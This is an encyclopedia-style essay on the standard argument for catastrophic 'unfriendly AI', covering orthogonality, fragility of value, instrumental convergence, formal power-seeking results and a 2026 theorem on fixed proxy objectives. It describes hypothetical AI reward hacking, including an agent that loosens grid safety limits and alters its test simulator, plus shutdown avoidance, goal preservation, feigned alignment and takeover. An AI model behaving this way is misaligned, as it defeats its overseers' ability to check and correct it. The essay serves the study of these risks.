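# Unfriendly AI as a catastrophic outcome: the standard argument and its use as a baseline for comparing futures

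## What unfriendly AI means and what a baseline does

Unfriendly artificial intelligence is AI that is powerful enough to do humanity great harm and has goals that give it reason to do so. The term dates from the early 2000s, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and a few others began to argue that people might build such a system without meaning to, and that the result could be as bad as human extinction. Their argument is now the standard one in discussions of long-term risk from AI. Writers also use the unfriendly AI future as a baseline for judging other futures, asking for instance whether permanent rule by a human dictator would be better or worse, or whether humanity would do better never to build very powerful AI at all.

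The LessWrong Wiki's *Unfriendly artificial intelligence*, an entry on a community site devoted largely to these questions, defines an AI as unfriendly if it could cause great harm and doing so would serve its goals. The AI need not be hostile to people, just as a builder who drains a marsh need not dislike the frogs. A Friendly AI is an AI of similar power whose makers designed it so that its effects are good for people.

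Some systems are neither friendly nor unfriendly. Yudkowsky's later entry *Friendly AI* gives the examples of a rock and a "genie" that considers only short-term objectives. So a developer who fails to build a Friendly AI has not necessarily built an unfriendly one, because the system may be too limited to count as either.

### Where the terms come from

Yudkowsky set out the idea of Friendly AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), published by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky defined Friendliness by behavior. An AI advanced enough to make real-world plans should act in ways that benefit humans and do not harm them. Yudkowsky left open what internal processes would produce that behavior, but ruled out designs that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because they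 would stop working once the AI improved. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force. That leaves the AI's goals, which the later debate has mostly been about.

The better-known statement is Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). When Yudkowsky circulated a draft, he described it as the new standard introduction to the subject and asked people who linked to the 2001 study to link to the chapter instead. The chapter treats an AI as an "optimization process", meaning a system that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Yudkowsky gives the example of a passenger being driven to the airport in a strange city, who cannot predict any of the driver's turns but can predict with confidence where the car will end up.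 Similarly, people who cannot foresee what a very intelligent AI will do may still foresee the result if they know its goal.

Researchers have mostly dropped this vocabulary. According to LessWrong's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, "AI alignment" replaced "Friendly AI" from around 2015. A reader's comment that Language Log reproduces in *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* says people were confused because the technical meaning of "friendly" and "unfriendly" was some way from the plain one. The newer words are not exact synonyms. An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers or users intended, which is a matter of degree and does not depend on how powerful the AI is. A chatbot that flatters its users is misaligned to some extent, but it is not an unfriendly AI because it could not do harm on the necessary scale.

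### The paperclip maximizer

The usual illustration comes from Bostrom (2003), *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The essay is about superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, warns against assuming that such a mind would have humanlike motives. It might wish only to serve humanity, or it might have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change it. Bostrom writes that this could happen if a well-meaning team made a serious mistake in designing the goal system. The superintelligence would then convert first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

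The machine in the story could kill people out of indifference, without disliking them. People are made of matter that could be turned into paperclips. They also occupy land, use energy and might interfere. An AI that gives human lives no weight has no reason to spare people when killing them would help it make more paperclips.

The paperclip story is an illustration, not a forecast. An entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody was likely to build such a machine and because the goal carries little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The point is supposed to apply to goals that sound much better. The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* describes an AI whose goal is to increase the number of smiles, as a proxy for human happiness. Such an AI might rearrange human faces or fill the galaxy with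 tiny smiling ones.

Many readers took the story to be about an AI whose makers gave it a foolish instruction. The AI Alignment Forum entry reports that Yudkowsky has since said the intended lesson was different. In his version, the makers aim at some other goal, but the AI's internal processes settle on a target that looks arbitrary to humans. Bostrom's 2003 wording is loose enough to cover both readings. The distinction matters more for preventing the outcome than for judging how bad it would be.

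### The standard argument in four steps

The argument that such an outcome is a real danger has four steps. First, an AI can have almost any goal, since high intelligence does not by itself bring good goals (the orthogonality thesis). Second, it is hard to give an AI the right goals, because people value many things and a future that lacks even one of them may have lost most of its worth (the fragility of value). Third, with most of the wrong goals, an AI would have reason to take control, since survival and resources help with nearly any aim (instrumental convergence). Fourth, a superintelligence that tried to take control could succeed. If all four steps hold, a superintelligence will be unfriendly, with disastrous results, unless its makers succeed at the difficult task of giving it the right goals.

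People who reject the conclusion do not always reject the same step. In an exchange recorded in Caplan (2016), Yudkowsky asked Bryan Caplan, a skeptical economist, which of a list of premises he denied. The list opens with orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Caplan readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but complained that the rest of the first item was too full of jargon to judge.

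The fourth step often gets the most attention, but it proves little without the others. Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic uses the name "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" for the mistake of inferring what an AI will do from what it could do. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it may not want to, so it does not follow that the future will be full of them. The same mistake occurs in "A powerful AI could wipe out humanity, so we should not build one" and in "A powerful AI could save millions of lives, so we should build one". The first three steps of the standard argument are meant to supply the missing motive.

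### Default and baseline

The unfriendly AI outcome does two separate jobs in this literature, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

To call unfriendly AI the default is to claim that it will probably result if somebody builds a superintelligence and nobody does anything special to make it friendly. The LessWrong Wiki makes a strong version of the claim, that almost any powerful general AI would be lethal unless its makers had explicitly programmed it to be benevolent. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter is more careful, and declines to predict what "AIs" in general will do because the range of possible minds is too wide. It compares the makers of an AI to civil engineers. A particular bridge stays up because someone who understood the forces involved chose a design that would, not because bridges in general stay up. Yudkowsky then guesses that the problem of Friendly AI is probably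 solvable, but that nobody will get around to solving it in time.

When used as a baseline, the same outcome is a fixed point on a scale of value, often set at zero, from which other futures count as better or worse. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the record of a discussion with the charitable funder, one speaker wonders how many "worse-than-paperclipping AIs" lie close to Friendly ones among all possible designs. The phrase makes sense only if paperclipping already has a definite place on that scale, but it implies nothing about how likely paperclipping is.

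Suppose Ann puts the chance of an unfriendly superintelligence at 2 percent because she expects ordinary engineering to produce decent goals. She rejects the default claim, but she can still use the baseline. When someone describes a permanent world dictatorship, she can ask whether she would prefer that or the paperclips. Ben thinks the chance is 90 percent unless developers solve a very hard problem, so he accepts the default claim. But he doubts that the resulting futures are similar enough to serve as a single baseline. Some might contain nothing but machinery, while others might contain enormous numbers of happy minds that the AI had created for its own reasons. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that even a takeover by an AI with no feelings, together with human extinction, need not be a catastrophe if the AI goes on to create many beings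 whose lives go well.

Treating the two claims as one leads to bad inferences. Showing that a dictatorship would be better than an unfriendly AI makes a case for the dictatorship only if unfriendly AI is a likely enough alternative, and the ranking alone cannot establish that.

### Existential catastrophe and expected value

Almost every comparison also uses the term "existential catastrophe", which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The 2008 chapter takes a similar definition from Bostrom. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Convergence Analysis notes in *Are existential risks just about humanity* that Ord does not mean to exclude animals or whatever species might succeed our own.

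Greaves gives three reasons not to define existential catastrophe simply as human extinction. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only early extinction can be the catastrophe. Replacement by another intelligent and sentient species might be no great loss from an impartial point of view. And some terrible futures have plenty of people in them, such as one in which a totalitarian regime keeps most of humanity in misery forever. Her working solution is to count any event that is roughly as bad as early extinction, or worse. She acknowledges that some philosophers do not think early extinction would be very bad, or bad at all. They would need a different benchmark. By her definition, an unfriendly AI could cause an existential catastrophe while leaving people alive, and whether killing everyone would always be one depends partly on what came afterward.

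There is a further difficulty about timing. If an AI seized control tomorrow, nobody could be certain that its rule would last, so nobody could yet be certain that most of the future's value was gone. Greaves considers getting around this by defining a catastrophe as a large drop in expected value. The expected value of a choice is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up:

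EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here each p is a probability, each v is the value of the matching outcome, and the probabilities add up to 1.

The formula also gives the numbers on a baseline scale a definite meaning. Suppose that, on a scale where the unfriendly AI future is 0 and a future with a successful Friendly AI is 100, someone rates a world that never builds superintelligence at 40. A project with a 30 percent chance of success and a 70 percent chance of an unfriendly AI has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30, so this person should prefer not to build. At a 50 percent chance of success, the expected value is 50, and they should prefer to build. A rating of 40 means that the person is indifferent between a world without superintelligence and a gamble with a 40 percent chance of success.

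Putting the baseline at zero is harmless, like calling the freezing point of water zero degrees, because only the distances between outcomes matter. If the same person decides that an unfriendly AI future would contain a great deal of suffering and lowers it to −50, leaving the other two outcomes unchanged, the break-even chance of success rises from 40 to 60 percent. Adding 50 to all three numbers returns the unfriendly future to zero and gives 0, 90 and 150, but the break-even chance is still 60 percent (90 divided by 150). Setting the baseline at zero therefore does not show that the unfriendly AI future is neutral, empty, or as good as nonexistence.

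Some writers replace the whole sum with the simpler rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Under either rule, a bleak view of unfriendly AI is compatible with different policies. In the essay that introduced the paperclip maximizer, Bostrom thought that someone would probably build superintelligence sooner or later, and that a friendly one could protect humanity from other dangers, such as weapons based on advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both risks in turn. He concluded that the safest course was to develop superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care.

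Anyone who wants to make a comparison of this kind, or to check someone else's, has to do the following, roughly in this order:

1. Decide whether an AI's goals would in fact miss what people value.
2. Decide whether a powerful AI with the wrong goals would take control.
3. Estimate how likely the outcome is, using the behavior of trained models and the estimates that researchers and forecasters have given.
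4. Describe what an unfriendly AI future would contain, and put a value on it.
5. Set it beside success with Friendly AI, extinction from other causes, and a world that never builds superintelligence.
6. Set it beside the harder cases: takeover by a human group, a gradual loss of control, and near misses, in which an AI has almost the right goals.
7. Combine the values with the probabilities to reach a decision.

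## First premise: an AI's goals would miss what people value

The first two steps of the standard argument, orthogonality and the fragility of value, must explain why a well-meaning developer would probably get an AI's goals wrong and why the error would matter so much.

### Intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis and gave it its usual form, which is that almost any degree of intelligence can in principle go together with almost any final goal. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from geometry. If intelligence is one axis of a graph and goals are the other, nearly every point represents a possible mind.

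Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. The thesis is hard to deny on that definition, because a good planner can plan for any goal. A chess program that searches for winning moves would search just as well for losing ones if a programmer reversed the sign of its score.

Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Bostrom also says that a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on an island, would be easier to give an AI than humanlike values, but this is a separate claim that doesn't follow from the thesis.

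A common objection is that a mind far wiser than any human would work out what is truly good and then do it. Bostrom's reply starts from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every moral truth and have no desire to act on it. Even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, an AI might have stronger desires that override them. It might also never form those beliefs, or its makers might build it so differently that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

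Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future normally, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could plan very well either way, for example by moving all his dental appointments to Tuesdays. Similarly, an AI could lack whatever faculty a mind needs to grasp moral truth and still plan better than any human.

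In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky answers a similar objection, that a superintelligence would notice its goal was wrong and rewrite it. A paperclip maximizer chooses whichever action leads to the most paperclips, so it would rewrite its goal only if doing so led to more paperclips.

These replies answer the claim that an intelligent paperclip maximizer is impossible, but they are weaker against the claim that one is unlikely. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, suggested in a 2010 post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that enough real-world intelligence might tend to bring a sense of connectedness that discourages crushing other sentient beings, though he was no more certain of this than of the opposite. The orthogonality thesis does not rule out such a tendency, and only evidence about how real systems acquire their goals could show whether it exists.

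In a 2016 exchange with Yudkowsky, Bryan Caplan also distinguished what is possible from what is likely. He accepted instrumental convergence but called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or species is automatically nice, including humanity. He thought the conclusion needed the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that plausible, but only because governments would build un-nice AIs on purpose, which scared him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist. His other main disagreement was about whether AIs would gain capability quickly, which affects later steps of the argument.

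In the comments, Yudkowsky asked Caplan whether he was unworried because he thought a paperclip maximizer smarter than people would be harmless, because he thought no such machine would become much smarter than people, or because he thought nobody would make one except deliberately. Another commenter pointed out that Caplan could not easily blame only malicious governments, because he agreed with instrumental convergence, which seems to imply that people could easily build a dangerous AI by accident. How easily they could do so depends on how much error in an AI's goals people could tolerate.

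### Fragility of value

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values except the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. He also imagines a mind that wants the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. In the reverse case, an AI makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience and so cannot enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such a mind is possible. He claims that more than one omission of this kind would be fatal, but not that every one would be.

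Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind could lack boredom, even though boredom seems useful, because an efficient agent needs to explore only until more searching is no longer worthwhile. After that it should repeat the best option it has found. Humans evolved to enjoy novelty for its own sake, and an AI with a different origin need not share that taste.

Another complaint is that this view is parochial, since beings with very different values might build a splendid civilization. Yudkowsky does not think a good future has to look human, and says he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand. But he argues that such a future will not appear by chance, because only minds that already value variety and experience would bring it about. In *In Praise of Boredom*, also from 2009, he puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list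 of the most important human qualities, and says that humans might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just those few.

*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines fragility more generally. Value is fragile if slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization. A made-up example shows why the extreme optimization is essential to the definition. Suppose friendship and music share ten units of resources, and people value the product of the two amounts. Even a large amount of one is then worth nothing without some of the other.

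| Friendship | Music | Worth to people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose an AI wants only to maximize friendship. If it can move just one unit away from an even split, it does almost no harm, because the worth falls only from 25 to 24. The next four units lower the worth by 3, 5, 7 and 9. With x units of friendship, the worth is x(10 − x), which equals 25 − (x − 5)², so the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best split. An AI with full control puts all 10 units into friendship, which reduces the worth to zero even though people value friendship too.

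The result depends on multiplying the two goods. If people added them instead, every split would be worth 10 and the AI's narrow goal would lose no value. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive to the extent that human values combine like a product, so that a wonderful experience loses its worth if it repeats forever.

In another 2024 essay, *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith describes the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. It is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A slightly wrong goal may track the right one well among familiar options. But an extreme optimizer searches a much larger space, where the two goals may diverge, and the option that scores highest on the wrong goal may be no better by the right one than an option picked at random. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight,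 because it leaves open when and why the goals would diverge.

### A theorem about fixed objectives

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy try to state conditions under which this would happen. They start from reward hacking, in which an AI finds an unintended way to score well on its objective. Most earlier published examples are harmless, and designers can usually fix the objective once they notice the problem. That may not remain true as AIs become more capable.

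In this model, a designer cannot write down their preferences about outcomes exactly, so they give the AI an approximate objective, or proxy, that is fixed in advance. The proxy is "consequentialist", meaning it scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The AI learns how its environment works and then carries out the plan with the highest expected score.

The authors define a catastrophe as any performance below a safety threshold, which they set between the performance levels of two hypothetical AIs. The first knows nothing and acts at random, which makes it useless but mostly harmless. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there. The second understands its environment perfectly but has a random goal. It is much worse because it can rearrange the world to serve that meaningless goal. Under this definition, catastrophe includes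 much more than human extinction.

One example is an AI that maintains the software for a power grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

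The main theorem gives the least information about the designer's real preferences that a proxy must contain to keep performance above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D, where D = s log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b))

Here s is the safety threshold, and b is roughly the level that a capable AI with a random goal would reach, plus a margin for variation. D grows as b approaches zero, and is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. For the most attainable outcome, p is the chance that a capable AI could bring it about if it tried, averaged over possible environments. This matters because the designer does not know in advance which safe outcomes will be attainable. If each is attainable one time in a million, the proxy has to cover about a million of them.

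The size of the requirement depends heavily on these numbers. With s = 0.5, b = 0.001 and p = one in a million, D is about 4, so the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which any developer could supply. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The claim that a safe objective is out of reach depends on those estimates as well as on the theorem.

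The theorem also assumes that the worth of each outcome is independent of the worth of every other. Learning that a blackout on Monday is bad would therefore teach the AI nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. To address this, the authors prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups and all outcomes in a group are equally good. They argue that grouping would not help the AI much, because similar outcomes are usually attainable or unattainable together. But they still assume that the worth of one group reveals nothing about the worth of another, and they leave other kinds of generalization to future work. This is the weakest part of the case, since machine learning works by generalizing from examples.

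Their other main result is that limiting an AI's capability can avert the catastrophe and even make a bad proxy useful. Under fairly mild conditions, however little information the designer supplies, there is some proxy and some limit on optimization with which the AI does better than any uninformed policy. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". In the example of friendship and music, suppose the split starts at 2–8, worth 16. An AI that maximizes friendship raises the worth to 25 at 5–5, then lowers it to 16 at 8–2 and finally to 0. The AI is helpful if someone stops it early enough, but the theorem does not specify where to stop.

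Developers already limit optimization by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself during training, or by ending training early, but a limited AI can also do less good. An AI that keeps learning what people want as it acts might be a more attractive option. The theorem does not cover that case, because it assumes a proxy fixed in advance. It also does not settle what happens with models that developers train, freeze and then release. Marklund and colleagues note that such models are not explicitly maximizing an objective once in use, although some people worry that they might behave as if they were.

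### The "Scary Idea"

In a 2010 post on the IEET site, Goertzel complained that nobody had set out a clear argument for the danger. He was building a general AI system called OpenCog and had held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organization. He used the name "Scary Idea" for a view he found common at the institute, that anyone who built advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race.

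Goertzel reconstructed the argument as best he could from the institute's writings and his discussions with its supporters. In his version, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly. Human value is complex and fragile, so giving an AI roughly human values might not be enough. An AI might also improve itself too quickly for anyone to intervene, which would probably end badly unless the AI had started from a provably friendly design. Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but doubted the rest. He thought human value was "fairly robust", because it has changed throughout history and already takes many forms.

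History supports him only in part. People's values have changed a great deal, but people could always feel boredom, sympathy and pleasure, so history offers little evidence about what would happen if one of those feelings were missing.

Goertzel had a better objection to the point about random minds, which is that nobody is proposing to build one. He made it in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director. Goertzel wanted to build a mind with a roughly humanlike design and friendly-looking goals, raise it in a caring way and integrate it into society. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) uses aircraft to make a similar point about good futures. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly, but powered flight is common because people designed for it. Similarly, even if few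 possible minds are friendly, a careful developer could still be likely to build a friendly one.

Kaj Sotala agreed with Goertzel's complaint. In a 2012 draft, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, he tried to show that even Goertzel's carefully raised AI would very possibly be unfriendly. An AI that learns from human behavior has to work out the concepts behind it, and the same behavior fits many different concepts. Humans reach similar answers because they share inbuilt biases, which the AI would lack. Its makers could not easily check its concepts, because they would have to infer them from outside. Sotala argued that a powerful AI might exploit any difference between its concepts and human ones. He suggested that an AI with a mostly correct picture of the world but a different concept of time might end up destroying humanity.

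One commenter objected that Google Maps takes people to the McDonald's they have in mind without understanding what a McDonald's is, and asked why a far more intelligent system would misread an instruction to make people happy. Sotala replied that an AI does not decide what to want by interpreting its programming, just as people get hungry without first asking what purpose hunger evolved to serve. He added that if he discovered he was a robot built by a scientist for some purpose, he would not start wanting to serve that purpose.

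This explains why an AI might keep a wrong goal after learning what its makers intended. Sotala's argument also depends on the claim that every small difference in concepts would be disastrous, which this explanation does not show.

### How close is close enough

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, observes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that people's values differ and might still differ after long reflection. Human values therefore cover a region rather than a single point. If an AI's values fell in that region, the result should be no worse for most people than a future run by other humans. The acceptable region may be larger still, because incentives can make even quite bad people behave tolerably. Grace expects incentives to work less well on a very capable AI, however.

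Grace also thinks "fragile" is the wrong word. Yudkowsky's examples remove some part of human value completely, which reveals little about smaller errors. A face without a nose does not look human. A child drawing from memory might leave the nose out, but image generators trained on photographs almost never do. Similarly, a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, but an AI that learned from many examples would probably make smaller mistakes. Grace adds that she cannot describe a slight error in an AI's values that would be catastrophic.

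The example of friendship and music supports her in one case and not in another. Suppose an AI multiplies the two goods, as people do, but gives friendship slightly too much weight, so that it maximizes x^0.6 × y^0.4, where x is friendship and y is music. Even with full control, it stops at 6–4, and people lose only 1 of their 25. If the AI instead adds the goods, maximizing 0.6x + 0.4y, an extra unit of friendship is always worth more to it than a unit of music, so it goes all the way to 10–0. A developer who tested the two AIs only on splits between 4–6 and 6–4 could not tell them apart, because both would prefer more friendship throughout that range.

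Faces raise the same difficulty, because an image generator is built to produce typical faces, whereas an optimizer would look for whatever image scored highest on some test of what a face is. Marklund and colleagues cite *Deep neural networks are easily fooled*, a 2015 paper by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune about images that people cannot recognize but that networks identify with high confidence. An AI could likewise learn human values very well from ordinary cases and still go wrong if it searched hard enough for an extreme case. Grace herself mentions a different way to fail, in which training accidentally produces an AI whose real values could be almost anything, but which pretends to have the intended ones until it is free to act.

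On the other hand, if every small difference in values were fatal, people would have to fear one another's values too. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with happiness inside a simulation. By Yudkowsky's standard, their values would make the future worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree on most everyday choices with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

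Carlsmith thinks nobody has properly defended the convenient assumption that everyone would agree after enough reflection, though it could be true. He still thinks many humans with such power would produce something far better than paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values are survivable even under strong optimization, and defenders of fragility have to explain why an AI's values would differ from its makers' in a worse way.

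### Understanding and caring

Both sides have argued over evidence from large language models. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, showed part of the problem to be easier than MIRI researchers had expected. GPT-4 usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and followed instructions as people meant them.

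Barnett's claim is about "value identification", which means producing a usable function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. An AI could understand human values and still lie about them or say nothing, so understanding alone would not provide such a function. GPT-4, however, gives its judgments openly when people ask. Barnett thought that it was approaching the reliability of an average human, and that later models could serve as an adequate "human value function". He does not say that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI's researchers expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them.

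He quotes work from MIRI to show that its researchers had considered this difficult. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room because Mickey's instruction to fill a cauldron leaves out everything else he cares about. Soares called the story fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. An older essay by Yudkowsky describes a genie that grants a wish to get someone's mother out of a burning building in a way that kills her. Language models seldom make mistakes of this kind.

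Barnett reports that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger reply that the hard part was always making an AI care. Soares has written that most of the problem is directing a powerful mind toward any goal at all, not choosing the goal. A 2017 MIRI research agenda makes a comparison with evolution. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they still use contraception.

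Barnett has the stronger historical argument. His quotations suggest that MIRI's researchers expected trouble both in specifying the right goal and in getting an AI to pursue it. Bensinger has also acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become so good with language so early. But the distinction between knowing human values and caring about them is sound, and a model's skill at describing those values does not show that it would protect them if it had the power to do otherwise. A year later, Barnett put more weight on how models behave. Language models usually do what the user intended, and do not merely explain it. This is some evidence about what guides their actions, although it comes from situations in which people can still correct them.

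Even a good value function would be unsafe for some uses. If a developer told a superintelligence to find the outcome that a model like GPT-4 would rate most highly, it might find one that the model rated highly by mistake. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues applies to objectives that an AI learns from data as well as to ones that people write by hand. It does not cover an AI that asks people about each new plan and revises its objective based on their answers.

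## Second premise: a powerful AI with the wrong goals would take control

An AI with the wrong goals does little harm unless it has both a reason to seek power and a way to get it. The last two steps of the standard argument, instrumental convergence and the ability to win, are meant to show that it would have both.

### Shared means to different ends

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. He often used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he recalls that the previous speaker, who had discussed military robots, suggested the audience might rather hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that even those could be dangerous.

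The chess-playing robot can't play if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to stop them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro complains that very intelligent people resist this point, although his nine-year-old nephew can explain it to friends. The robot also needs computing power to run its algorithms, and in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) it wants money for chess books and tutors. It might make copies of itself and spread them out, so that losing one would matter less. Each copy would still try to survive, because it would be surer of its own commitment to chess than of the others'.

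Omohundro lists several such "drives": to improve oneself, to protect one's goals from modification, to protect oneself from harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. A drive, in his sense, is a tendency that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract it. He therefore uses the chess robot to warn about careless design and does not claim that every possible chess robot would try to preserve itself.

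Bostrom turned this into a general thesis in 2012. He defined a means as convergent if it would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. He concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such means. His list includes survival, unchanged final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Most of these are forms of power, and later writers often call the pursuit of them "power-seeking".

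Philosophers have disputed one item on the list, goal preservation. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rational agents need not preserve their goals, because an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to pursue a goal it still has. This is a fair point about an agent whose goal has already changed, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's point that, before the change, a paperclip maximizer would still judge it by its effect on paperclips. The rest of the list does not depend on goal preservation.

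### Counting the goals that favor staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove a version of the claim. They model the world as a finite set of states, like the positions in a game, each of which gives the agent some reward. They assume the agent is optimal, meaning it always acts to collect as much reward as possible. In the most widely applicable version of the result, the agent is also perfectly patient, so what matters is where it ends up.

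Suppose the agent can let someone shut it down, which leaves it in one state forever, or stay on and settle in any of n other states. To represent ignorance about its goal, draw the reward for each of the n + 1 states independently from the same continuous distribution. Every state is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is best with probability 1/(n + 1), so staying on is best with probability

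n/(n + 1)

This chance is 75 percent with three other states, and 99 percent with 99 other states. It rises because a larger share of the states the agent could favor can be reached only by staying on, even though the agent places no value on survival as such.

The theorem does not require independent draws. Take any four different rewards, say 0, 1, 2 and 10, and assign them to shutdown and the three other states in every possible order. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of the 24 orders, and another state gets it in the other 18, or 75 percent again. Turner and colleagues prove that there is a majority like this for any starting rewards, if one set of options contains a relabeled copy of the other plus additional options. They apply the result to Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost ends the game in a single final state, while staying alive leads to thousands of others. Most reward functions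 therefore favor avoiding the ghost, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score.

They define power as how well an agent can expect to do, on average, across many possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose the better of two states can expect 2/3, and one that can choose the best of three can expect 3/4. By this definition, moving to a position with more options usually increases an agent's power.

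The result applies to agents that plan perfectly in finite worlds, and real AIs don't plan perfectly or operate in such worlds. It also gives every assignment of rewards equal weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers try to choose good ones. They conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also say that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking leads an agent to disempower others.

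Later work applies a little more closely to trained systems. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar showed in 2023 that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation if it has learned one of the many goals that fit its training. But Turner himself has since argued that trained systems do not generally aim at reward, which is a reason to be cautious about applying any of these theorems to them.

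The philosopher David Thorstad objects to predicting an AI's choices by counting states. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the AI can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the AI has three others to choose from, the same arithmetic as before gives a 97 percent chance that the AI will prefer Dreamland. That would give developers an easy way to make AIs safe. But a sophisticated AI would more plausibly see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about equally, in which case the number of states on each side no longer settles what the AI will do.

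This objection shows that n/(n + 1) is informative only if the states correspond to differences that the AI cares about, and identifying them requires some knowledge of its goals. The objection does not show that an AI would accept shutdown.

### Predictions from random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow asks what follows if nobody knows anything about an AI's goals except that it pursues them rationally. He uses decision theory to study "Sia", a superintelligent agent with desires picked at random. He concedes that Sia would tend to favor choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, and give it more choices later. The tendency to keep its desires supports part of Bostrom's list. But Gallow does not find a general tendency to seek power, and he thinks the tendencies he does find give at best weak support to the conclusion that superintelligence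 would probably be catastrophic.

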